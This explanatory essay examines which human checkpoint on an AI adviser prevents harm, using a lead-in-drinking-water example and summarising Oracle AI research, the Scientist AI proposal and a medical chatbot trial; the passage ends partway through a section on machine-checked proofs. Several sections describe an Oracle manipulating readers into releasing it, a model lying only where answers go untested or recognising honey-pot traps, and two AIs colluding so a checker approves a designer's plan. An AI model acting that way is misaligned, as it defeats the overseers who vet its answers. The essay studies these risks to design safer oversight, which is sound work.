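# Which human check on an AI adviser prevents harm: choosing the question, vetting the answer or carrying it out

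## The three places where a person stands between an AI adviser and the world

An AI adviser is an AI system that answers questions or recommends actions but does not carry them out. Examples include a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and software that gives a bank a credit score for a loan applicant. A doctor or loan officer then prescribes the drug or refuses the loan. The argument that an adviser is safer than an AI that acts for itself depends largely on that person.

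The extreme case of an AI adviser is an Oracle, which the LessWrong forum's entry *Oracle AI* defines as a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name and later co-wrote a 2012 paper on how people might control such a system. The entry also distinguishes an "advisor", which works out what we ought to do, from a "question-answerer" and from a "predictor", which gives probabilities for future data. Here, "AI adviser" covers all of these, at any level of ability.

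Even an Oracle affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them. They can change or stop what follows at three checkpoints. Question choice means deciding what to ask the adviser, in what form, who may ask, and which questions are forbidden. Answer vetting means judging whether an answer is correct and safe before anyone relies on it. Execution means carrying out the advice, and includes the power to refuse, go slowly or stop halfway.

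### An engineer asks about lead

Suppose a city has old lead pipes and too much lead in its tap water. A water engineer asks an AI adviser how to reduce the lead, judges the change in chemical dosing it recommends, and makes the change. The usual treatments make the water less corrosive or add phosphate to form a protective film inside the pipes. The US Environmental Protection Agency has set the level at which utilities must act at 0.010 milligrams of lead per litre, starting with the first tap monitoring after 1 November 2027 (EPA, 2024).

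Suppose she asks which phosphate dose will lower lead the most. She will probably get a dose and hear nothing about digging up the pipes, although EPA lets a utility put off corrosion treatment if it replaces all its lead service lines within five years. She may not hear about the sewage works either, where phosphate also ends up. *Optimizing Phosphorus-Based Chemicals for Lead and Copper Control*, a Water Research Foundation webcast on eight water systems, covers the financial cost and environmental impact of this. Asking for the "optimal treatment" in EPA's sense would only partly help, because EPA defines it as the one that minimises lead and copper at the tap without breaking any national drinking water regulation, and that definition doesn't cover wastewater. Her question limits the answers she can get, and a reviewer who later checks whether the dose is right has little reason to notice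 options nobody asked about.

Now suppose the adviser recommends more of the blended phosphate that the plant already uses. This plausible advice may be wrong. EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Environmental Management*, a trade publication's account of EPA guidance, explains that excess polyphosphate, one ingredient of the blend, can sequester lead, or hold it in the water. A well-phrased question does not prevent this mistake, but vetting can catch it. The US federal rule, eCFR's *Description of corrosion control treatment requirements*, requires larger utilities that have lead service lines and exceed the action level to dig up some of those pipes and run candidate treatments through them in a test rig. Nobody drinks the water from the rig, so if the advice is bad, the utility loses only a test run.

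Execution gives the engineer results from the city's own pipes, which neither earlier checkpoint could. She can raise the dose in steps, in one district first, and reverse the change if the lead readings climb. But by then people are drinking the water. She also has to measure the right thing. According to *Optimized Corrosion Control Treatment* (2024), a slide deck from the engineering firm AE2S, the lead that moving water knocks loose is mostly particles, and it arrives with discoloured water that customers notice. Lead that dissolves because the water's chemistry has changed lasts longer and turns up only in sampling. If a utility adjusts its treatment because of a single high reading, the federal rule allows it 12 months after the change to complete follow-up sampling. An engineer who did the legal minimum could wait most of a year for results that would show she should stop.

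### Where the harm comes from

The blended phosphate answer is an honest error. Nobody designed it to get past a reviewer, so a second opinion, a pipe test and a tap sample each have a fair chance of exposing it.

Other answers go wrong because they serve an aim that isn't the asker's. A chemical supplier might have tuned the adviser to favour its own product. In the Oracle literature, the worry is about the system's own goals. LessWrong's entry mentions that an Oracle could use social engineering to exploit psychological weaknesses in the people around it. The flaw in such an answer will tend to be where the reviewer is least likely to look, and a persuasive explanation is weaker evidence. A test in real pipes remains useful because the adviser can't influence how lead dissolves. A narrow question also remains useful because it leaves the adviser less room to steer.

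The harm can also start with the asker. A manager might want the next round of samples to test below 0.010 milligrams per litre without any change to the water, and ask the adviser which houses to sample and how long to run the taps first. The answer may be accurate, in which case vetting for accuracy would pass it. If the manager also does the vetting and the sampling, nobody else is in a position to object. A limit set by someone else on what the adviser will answer could help, as could a technician who refuses to take the samples that way.

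*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar range of tasks for human overseers, including detecting inaccurate outputs, spotting malicious manipulation and judging fairness. The list is organized by what the overseer looks for, but sorting harms by where they start makes it easier to see which checkpoint could stop them.

### Circuit breakers, speed bumps and the removal test

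A person at a checkpoint may be a circuit breaker, who reliably stops harmful advice from taking effect, or a speed bump, who delays it but rarely changes the outcome. You can't tell which from the person's job title. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm, and separates real involvement from mere formality.

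An online summary of the law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists "friction" among the reasons to include a person, because slowing an automated system helps when its speed causes the damage. But the article itself also warns that a badly designed mix of person and machine can combine the faults of both, with human slowness holding up a fast system and human bias undermining a consistent one. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists considerable delay and possible automation bias among the limits of human review. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one's own evidence points the other way.

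Human checks also delay action on good advice. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the alarm (not an AI system) was right. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, it sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. An employee on his third day phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The human check was meant to prevent false callouts, but that night it mainly delayed the response.

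A checkpoint is decisive if removing it, while keeping the other two, would raise expected harm the most. Expected harm depends on both how likely each bad outcome is and how bad it would be. In the engineer's case, removing control over the question would let anyone at the utility ask the adviser anything, in any form. Removing vetting would mean that she acts on whatever answer comes back. Removing human execution would send the recommended dose straight to the pumps, making the adviser an agent.

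A check that catches many mistakes can still rank low on this test if another check would catch the same ones. Suppose the engineer's review catches most bad doses, but the crew raises the dose in small steps and samples every week, and so would have caught the same ones before they did much harm. Losing the review would then add little harm. A mediocre check can be decisive if it is the only one that ever notices a certain kind of mistake. Quantifying this requires an estimate of how often the checks fail together, which is hard to get.

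### Verifiability and stakes

Two properties of the advice affect which check prevents harm. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a person can tell a good answer from a bad one before acting on it. Stakes are how large the loss from acting on a bad answer would be, and whether anyone could undo it. Either can be high when the other is low, though high-stakes answers often seem hard to verify.

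Suppose the plant treats 50 million litres a day and the engineer wants 3 milligrams of phosphate in each litre. The adviser answers that she needs 150 kilograms a day. She can check that with a calculator in under a minute. The stakes are still high, because a misplaced decimal point would put the wrong dose in a whole city's water.

Then she asks whether phosphate or a change in acidity will leave less lead in the water, given the mineral scale that has built up in this city's pipes over decades. She can't check the answer with a calculation. If she plans to treat the city's water based on it, the stakes are high. If she only wants to decide which treatment to put in the test rig first, the stakes are lower because a wrong answer would only waste some laboratory time, but the answer is just as hard to verify.

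A utility can also pay to make a recommendation easier to verify, up to a point. The federal rule allows tests on small metal coupons as a cheap first screen, but larger utilities with lead lines must still run at least two other treatments, besides their current water, through harvested pipes, which is a more reliable test. Flushing can clear discoloured water from a pipe, but nobody can undo a child's exposure to lead.

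### Who fills the checkpoints

In a small town the engineer may well question the AI, judge its answer and turn the valve herself. She then has three chances to catch a mistake, but she brings the same gaps in her knowledge of polyphosphate to all three. US law divides the work of lead treatment. The utility recommends a treatment, the State approves it or designates another, and the utility installs it. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) describes a similar division for a project in which AI agents write code that converts one hard computational problem into another. People must select which conversions to pursue, verify that the algorithm is correct, construct the standard examples and authorise the final merge, while an automated pipeline handles much of the work between those steps.

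In other deployments, people fill only one or two of the three places. A loan officer who receives a score for every applicant doesn't choose the question. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice but cannot check it chooses the question and carries out the answer without vetting it.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show how much can hide behind the phrase "human in the loop". They borrow a device from computability theory, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause and consult an outside source. In their version the human is the oracle, the reverse of the AI safety usage. What matters to them is whether a consultation is a "real query", meaning that different replies from the person leave different sets of possible final outputs. A power to halt the machine with no output does not count. From there they get three kinds of setup:

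| Setup | Real queries to the human | With the water engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the result stand or stop it | The adviser gives one dosing plan, and she takes it or leaves it |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, at the end | The adviser gives several plans, and she picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The adviser asks about pipes, budget and wastewater as it goes, and may end up suggesting pipe replacement |

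The formal differences also matter in practice. A person can manage twenty yes-or-no questions asked one at a time, but the equivalent single choice at the end would mean choosing from a list of 2 to the power of 20 options, which is over a million.

A setup can also change from one kind to another even if no one redesigns it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders, and a person at the lender appeared to make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that where the lender relied heavily on the score, this counted as a solely automated decision, which EU data protection law generally forbids when it has legal or similar effects on someone. In the terms of Chiodo and colleagues, an endpoint action had become trivial monitoring.

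They favour involved interaction as the setup with the greatest potential for safety, because the person sees more intermediate steps and can steer at more of them. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that long exchanges bring fatigue and accumulated bias and make it harder to tell afterwards whose decision caused the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from 695 documented incidents, gives some support to the broader point that the arrangement matters. It finds that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation has deployed the system as well as on the model. The incidents involve agents, so the finding applies only loosely to advisers.

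The formal classification ranks setups by how far a person can shape the output, so a person who can only refuse ranks at the bottom. Yet an engineer who reliably refuses bad doses prevents harm, however little she influences the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues call the power to stop a crucial safety role. They cannot tell from the formalism whether the person will be able to use that power. The test driver of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 had full power to brake, but had been looking down for about six seconds, and the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

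## The case for choosing the question

Whoever chooses an AI adviser's questions has time to think, unlike the Uber test driver. She chooses before the AI answers, so nobody can have been persuaded by the answer or acted on it yet.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), set out rules for choosing an Oracle's questions. They distinguish asking for a prediction from asking for a solution to a problem. A prediction can affect the outcome once people read it, as when a forecast of a bank run sends depositors to the bank. A solution can meet every requirement the asker wrote down and still damage something she left out, such as the sewage works that receives the city's phosphate.

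Under their rules, people should ask narrow, specific questions and prefer those whose answers they can check, understand and, if need be, reverse. A design for a bulldozer meets this standard because engineers can read the drawings, work out the loads, build a single machine and scrap it if it's no good. But nobody could trace all the effects of a plan to reorganise the world economy or test it on another economy first, and people would have rearranged their lives around it before anyone knew whether it worked. The same Oracle, with the same skill and motives, could answer both requests, so the difference in risk comes from the question.

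They also suggest publishing the list of questions in advance and putting it to a vote that needs nine-tenths in favour. Just over a tenth of the voters could then block a question, which makes sense only if asking a bad question does far more harm than leaving a good one unasked. Publishing the list gives outsiders time to notice gaps. A wastewater chemist who read the lead engineer's list might well ask about the sewage works. But the procedure suits a few momentous questions to a very powerful system, not everyday uses such as a doctor seeking advice with a patient in the room.

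### Oracles that can answer only some questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build the restrictions into the Oracle itself. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises a reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest reward. Such an Oracle will always give that answer. Vetting doesn't help under these assumptions, because the answer is by definition one that leads its readers to release it. People can still control which answers the Oracle can give and which ones earn a reward.

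A low-bandwidth Oracle can only pick from a list of permitted answers. At the extreme, the list is "yes" and "no", and neither is likely to persuade anyone to release a superintelligence. To allow more answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do damage and permit only shorter ones. A five-bit limit, for instance, allows 32 answers. The Oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it could gain by spreading a dangerous message across a series of harmless-looking answers.

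This rules out asking for a blueprint or a written explanation. Splitting a ten-bit question, which has 1,024 possible answers, between two Oracles is a safe way round the limit only if people can confirm the first five bits and settle the first Oracle's reward before they start the second. People should also avoid questions whose answers make themselves true. If the Oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share because the Oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer stays the same whether or not the Oracle gives one. "Which of these six treatments will leave the least lead in our test pipes?" qualifies if the utility runs all six, because announcing an answer doesn't affect how lead dissolves.

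The subject matter can still be difficult. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project on a list will do best. It could fund the Oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then base the Oracle's reward on how much better its pick turned out, even if that judgement is subjective.

Their counterfactual Oracle can give answers of any length, because it earns nothing from answers that people read. It works in four steps:

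1. People ask about a quantity F that an automated system can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The Oracle produces a number, o.
3. Usually, the operators switch the Oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read o.
4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides o from everyone for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The automated system waits for the true value of F and pays the Oracle according to how close o came.

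The Oracle's reward uses a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value is minus the variance of F, minus the square of the gap between o and the mean of F. The Oracle is rewarded only if there is an erasure, so the relevant mean and variance are those of F given an erasure. Nobody reads o in that case, so o can't influence F, and the Oracle can raise its expected reward only by closing the gap. It therefore does best by reporting the value of F it expects when nobody sees its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating a reader.

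This design rules out a different set of questions. People have to specify F precisely enough for a machine to score the answer. They can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if they will actually test it after an erasure, without having seen the advice. They also must not put the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

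Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company due to make 6 would make 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were hidden from people. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting profits in a world without the forecast. Rewarding an Oracle for accuracy on published forecasts would be worse. It could answer 10.5 for the same company and be exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would have raised the profit by three-quarters, and a reviewer who compared it with the outcome would find no error.

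The experiment illustrates the incentive but provides little evidence about a superintelligence. The two designs also depend on people ensuring that the permitted list contains no dangerous answer and that the Oracle cannot tamper with the automated scoring.

### The question nobody thought to ask

Restrictions like these deal with an adviser that might deceive. John Wentworth's forum post *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes harm from one that answers correctly. Suppose someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. If he had asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, the model would have answered yes, but he never asked. Eventually other people work out how to do this, and anyone can build a thermonuclear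 weapon at home.

A reviewer who checked the design for accuracy would approve it. The man who built it would see only a generator that runs well, however slowly he worked. Restricting the model to a few responsible users wouldn't be enough, because he meant no harm. He needed to ask one more question before he published. Choosing the question is therefore the decisive check here under the removal test.

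A comment under the post gives a reason to expect that the adviser won't mention the danger. Suppose every easy fusion design also works as a bomb, and 99% of the people who invent one notice this and keep quiet. The other 1% miss the danger and write up their designs. A model that imitates human writing will then produce the kind of article they would write.

Wentworth himself argues that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions, because the most valuable use of a powerful AI is on problems too complicated for people to know what to ask. He compares it to a table saw. Everyone can see how a saw might hurt them, yet some manufacturers now build saws that stop when the blade touches skin. He accepts that designers still have to ask at least some of the right questions, but thinks it is much better for them to do this once than for every user to do it every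 time.

So the case for question choice is stronger when the designer makes the choice. A designer could have the adviser ask the same follow-up questions about every design it produces, such as whether someone could turn it into a weapon and where the waste goes. Another commenter proposes that the system keep talking to the user until she clearly understands and accepts the consequences. In both cases the user doesn't have to think of the bomb, although someone must have thought of weapons in general to put them on the fixed list.

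### Asking for probabilities instead of plans

When someone asks an AI adviser for a plan, the adviser decides what goes into it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing that discretion. Its "Scientist AI" would explain observations and give the probability that a statement is true, but would have no goals and take no actions. The water engineer would ask it how likely the tap samples are to stay below the action level for lead a year after she raises the phosphate dose, and how likely if she changes the acidity instead. She could then ask how likely each option is to cause trouble at the sewage works. She would put the plan together herself, so the adviser would have fewer opportunities to hide a step that served some other end.

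The proposal also borrows the counterfactual idea. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, people can ask for the probability of an event in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. A second copy of the system could act as a guardrail and block an answer if releasing it would, for example, sway an election.

A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains how the wording of a question would matter. The training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If the engineer asked how likely a supplier is to write that polyphosphate is safe in lead pipes, she would learn what suppliers write. To learn whether it is safe, she would have to ask how likely the claim is to be true. Today's language models learn largely from what people write, and the separation is meant to keep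 the predictor from imitating people instead.

The guardrail also uses a formula, which compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. The system estimates both before releasing an answer. If they are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, answering makes the odds of harm about ten times higher, which raises their natural logarithm by about 2.3. If this increase exceeds a threshold set in advance, the system returns no prediction. Software would then help choose the question, by refusing questions that the asker didn't know were dangerous.

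Bengio and colleagues also prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors with a similar training error. The second measures how far training could increase that share. They argue that the first is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect the second to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The bound holds if the proof's conditions are met, but they have not measured either number in a working system. They also give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that sorts claims from facts. The bound does not cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power.

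The probability an adviser gives may depend on how the asker splits up the question. Suppose the engineer asks for the chance that lead exceeds the limit and gets 10%. She then splits the question, and the adviser gives an 80% chance that the scale in the pipes is stable, with a 5% risk of exceeding the limit if it is and 50% if it isn't. That comes to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%. By the law of total probability, the two answers should be the same. If they aren't, anyone who wants the lower figure can get it by choosing the wording. The Scientist AI's training would penalise such mismatches. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models are consistent in this way without special training, and cites earlier findings that language models break simpler rules, including the one that two things together can't be more likely than either alone.

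### What people leave out when they ask

Most of this argument concerns systems that nobody has built, but there is direct evidence that good answers from ordinary chatbots depend on what people put in. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home falls ill, including the person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. They agreed on the best course of action for each, from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant then played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups could consult a language model, while the control group used whatever they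 normally would, mostly search engines or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

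Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see whether the model had ever mentioned a relevant condition:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

The model that did worst on the full scenarios did best in conversation. On average, scores fell by about 26 points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the participant's final answer. So at most about 44% of the gap arose before a relevant condition came up. The rest arose when participants failed to pick out a relevant condition the model had named, which is a failure of vetting.

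The models caused some of the first loss. In two of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, a model focused on a single stray term in the message. But in 16 of the 30, the participant's opening message left out relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person whose scenario was gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others, whose scenario was bleeding around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

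The second person had no obvious way to notice the mistake, because the advice was reasonable for the headache as described. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them. An adviser that did the same would partly choose the question itself. One participant used the choice of question differently, holding back a symptom and later using it to test the conditions the model suggested.

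The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much stronger and may ask better follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people who use them will do better. Their participants were also acting out a script at a keyboard. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

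### Objections and replies

Over enough uses, someone will ask the dangerous question or forget the vital one. One commenter on Wentworth's post compares each use to rolling a die. If users slip once in 10,000 uses on average, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 10,000 uses is about 63%. Another commenter replies that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and that the risk could keep shrinking fast enough for the total to stay small. That argument is reasonable for accidents that people survive and learn from, but weak for garage bombs. A more convincing reply is that some limits don't depend on the user. For example, an Oracle that answers only yes or no won't hand over a blueprint, however many people ask.

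A refusal also achieves little if a rival puts the same question to another system. Robert Wiblin, introducing his 2026 podcast interview with Bengio, mentions critics who think that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. He also gives what was until recently the biggest practical objection, that the world wants agents. Bengio argues that the new design need not cost more, that developers could build it in stages, and that the honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. If he is right about the last point, the design can meet the demand for agents, but the system will no longer be only an adviser. Competition is still a weak reason to prefer either of the other two checks, because a company that will ask its system anything is unlikely to vet the answers more carefully than its rivals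 or to act on them more slowly.

The objection that this check is circular is harder to answer. To choose safe questions, someone must already know which answers are dangerous, and people who knew that would hardly need the adviser. Limiting the form of the answer avoids part of this problem, because people can require a single number, or one item from a list of 32, without foreseeing the answer. But someone still has to estimate how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous, and even a short answer to a bad question can do harm, such as a "yes" to whether a utility can stop treating its water. The Scientist AI's guardrail would leave the judgement to the predictor, which helps only if the predictor can recognise the hazard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the available data would allow it to do so.

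A limit on questions does nothing against a malicious asker who controls the system. The manager who wants to game the lead samples can easily take his question off the forbidden list. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs protect the people asking from the Oracle, but don't stop them from using it to harm others. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, along with questions crafted to trick the system. The usual reply is that a developer or regulator should set the limits, so that the people asking can't change them. One commenter on the fusion scenario agrees and recommends that developers keep such models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, off the open internet. That would stop the manager if he only rents access to the adviser, but if he has his own copy, he can remove any limit on its questions.

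## The case for vetting the answer

Someone who limits what an adviser can be asked has to guess which answers would be dangerous before seeing them. A reviewer can examine the answer itself before anyone acts on it. She can repeat a calculation, look up a source or ask a colleague, and if she finds a fault, she can easily discard the answer. It matters little whether the fault is an honest error or an attempt to mislead her, provided she can find it. If reviewers can do this reliably, people can ask almost anything, and whoever carries out the advice will rarely need to stop halfway.

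### Checking is often easier than finding

Suppose someone asks an adviser which two primes multiply to 8,051. Finding them by hand could mean trying 23 primes in order, from 2 up to 83, before one divides the number exactly. If the adviser answers 83 and 97, the person can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. No publicly known method could recover two well-chosen 300-digit primes from their product in a human lifetime, but a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second. The person checking doesn't need to know how the adviser found the factors or why it offered them.

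In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is "Is there a route of under 500 kilometres through these 60 sampling sites?" The evidence is the route itself, and anyone can check it by adding up the distances. Most computer scientists believe that finding the evidence is sometimes much harder than checking it, though nobody has proved it.

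A "no" is harder to check, because if the adviser replies that no such route exists, the engineer has nothing to add up. Many safety claims have the same problem. "This plan has no serious side effects" covers every effect the plan could have, so one serious side effect disproves it, but a reviewer who finds none may have missed one.

How much a check leaves open depends on the kind of answer:

| Answer | How a person can check it | What the check leaves open |
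|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| A formal proof | Run it through a proof checker | Whether the theorem is the one people meant |
| A computer program | Run tests and read the code | Inputs nobody tried, and well-hidden security holes |
| A treatment for lead in pipes | Run it in a test rig | The rest of the city's pipes, and the sewage works |
| A plan to reorganise an economy | Argue about it | Nearly everything |

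Checking the first two provably takes little work. Checking the program or the treatment is usually easier than finding it, as long as nobody has deliberately hidden a flaw. People can only hope that the economic plan is also easier to check than to find.

A second AI system can sometimes make vetting an answer easier. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that people are poor at finding bugs in code. But if another language model identifies the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than she could have found it. This helps only with the bugs that the second model reports. If it reports none, the reviewer still can't verify that the code has no bugs.

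### Testing a random sample

Thoroughly checking every answer could take as much work as doing without the adviser. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes checking only a sample. People would ask the Oracle many questions, wait for all the answers, choose perhaps a thousand at random, and test those exhaustively.

If a share r of all the answers is bad, the chance that 1,000 random ones all pass is (1 − r)^1000. For r = 0.3%, that is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So if the testers find no fault in 1,000 random answers, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. The scheme is practical because this bound hardly depends on how many answers the adviser gives, so the same 1,000 tests would do for ten thousand answers or ten million.

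An error rate of 0.3% allows about 30 bad answers in every 10,000. The utility could tolerate that if the adviser were sorting customer complaints, but not if the adviser were setting doses for the whole city. Establishing a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

The scheme also works better against carelessness than against a rare, deliberate lie. Suppose an Oracle gives 10,000 answers and people test 1,000 of them. If only one answer is false, there is a 90% chance that they don't test it. If the Oracle's plan needs ten false answers, the chance that they test none of them is about 35%, and for thirty it is about 4%. Armstrong also counts the risk of getting caught as a benefit, since it gives the Oracle a reason to behave, but that reason is weak if the Oracle only has to lie once.

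People must be able to solve the questions themselves, given enough time, or they can't test the answers exhaustively. The Oracle must also be unable to tell which answers they will test. Armstrong therefore wants the answers for testing to be chosen at random after the Oracle has given them. He warns against special test questions, which the Oracle might recognise and answer differently. He has the same worry about "honey-pots", forbidden prizes that people leave within the Oracle's reach to see whether it takes them. He thinks these are useful during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

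The first condition rules out the questions for which people would most want a superintelligence. Mixing a few questions with untestable answers in with the ordinary ones doesn't help, because the Oracle could work out which answers nobody can test, lie on those, and still earn an excellent score by being honest on the rest. Even for ordinary advisers, a thorough test may take too long. The lead engineer can't test a thousand sets of harvested pipes, so the method suits large numbers of similar, small questions. If a few answers matter much more than the rest, she can test all of those and a random sample of the others.

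### Asking several advisers

A reviewer who can't test an answer can still check whether other advisers agree with it. Armstrong suggests putting the same question to several slightly different Oracles that can't communicate. A lie works only if they all tell it. If their goals differ and none has information about the others' goals, they are unlikely to choose the same lie, and the truth is the easiest answer for them to agree on.

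Comparing two advisers' answers can catch most honest errors. Suppose that each adviser gets 10% of questions wrong, that their errors are independent, and that each question has nine equally likely wrong answers. They will then give the same wrong answer to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.11%, of the questions. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the figure rises to 1%, and two Oracles that both lie will always agree. Comparison therefore works best on long, detailed answers, whereas the low-bandwidth Oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke is safest with short ones.

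Independence is the weak point, since advisers that learned from the same documents may repeat the same mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also doubts that very capable systems would stay independent. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, he imagines an AI whose goal is to make staples designing a machine, and another whose goal is to make paperclips checking the design for its human owners. The designer could commit itself to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can reason about the designer's code well enough to rely on this commitment, it does better by approving the design, even if the two never exchange a message. People can't join the bargain because they can't verify such a commitment.

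This worry is about systems far more advanced than today's. But even Armstrong, who proposed both random testing and comparison, judges such checks "probably too uncertain to rely on" and expects more from work on the Oracle's motivation.

### Proofs that a machine can check

One kind of vetting requires no trust in the adviser. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat computer algebra systems, which solve equations and integrals, as primitive Oracles for mathematics. These programs are useful but sometimes wrong. For example, a program asked for the integral of x^n may return x^(n+1)/(n+1) without warning that this fails when n = −1, where the formula divides by zero and the right answer is the natural logarithm of x. A mathematician would probably notice, but if the integral is one step in a long calculation, the error may affect every later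 step. Sarma and Hay also worry that a superintelligent system could exploit such flaws to mislead its user.

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple proof checker can check the finished steps mechanically, usually with far less computing. Because it checks only the steps, the result doesn't depend on how able, careful or well-meaning the adviser is, or on any explanation the adviser adds. People still have to trust the checker, but it can be a small program that many people have examined.

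Problems return when the proof relies on a less careful tool. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that n^5 ≤ 5^n for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The proof assistant Isabelle handled the logic, and the algebra program Maple expanded (x + 1)^5. Neither could have completed the proof alone, but the result is only as trustworthy as Maple's algebra. One remedy is to build the algebra system inside the proof assistant, so that it has to prove each simplification, but this means redoing an enormous amount of programming. Another is to flag the steps that rely on algebra software and trust the result less, especially if such a step comes early.

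In 2017 the main obstacle was the labour of writing a proof in this form, which was often harder than writing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. Companies therefore mostly used such proofs for computer chips and software whose failure would be very costly. AI systems can now do much of that writing.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that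 lets a computer check each step. For the rest, readers had to judge the written argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

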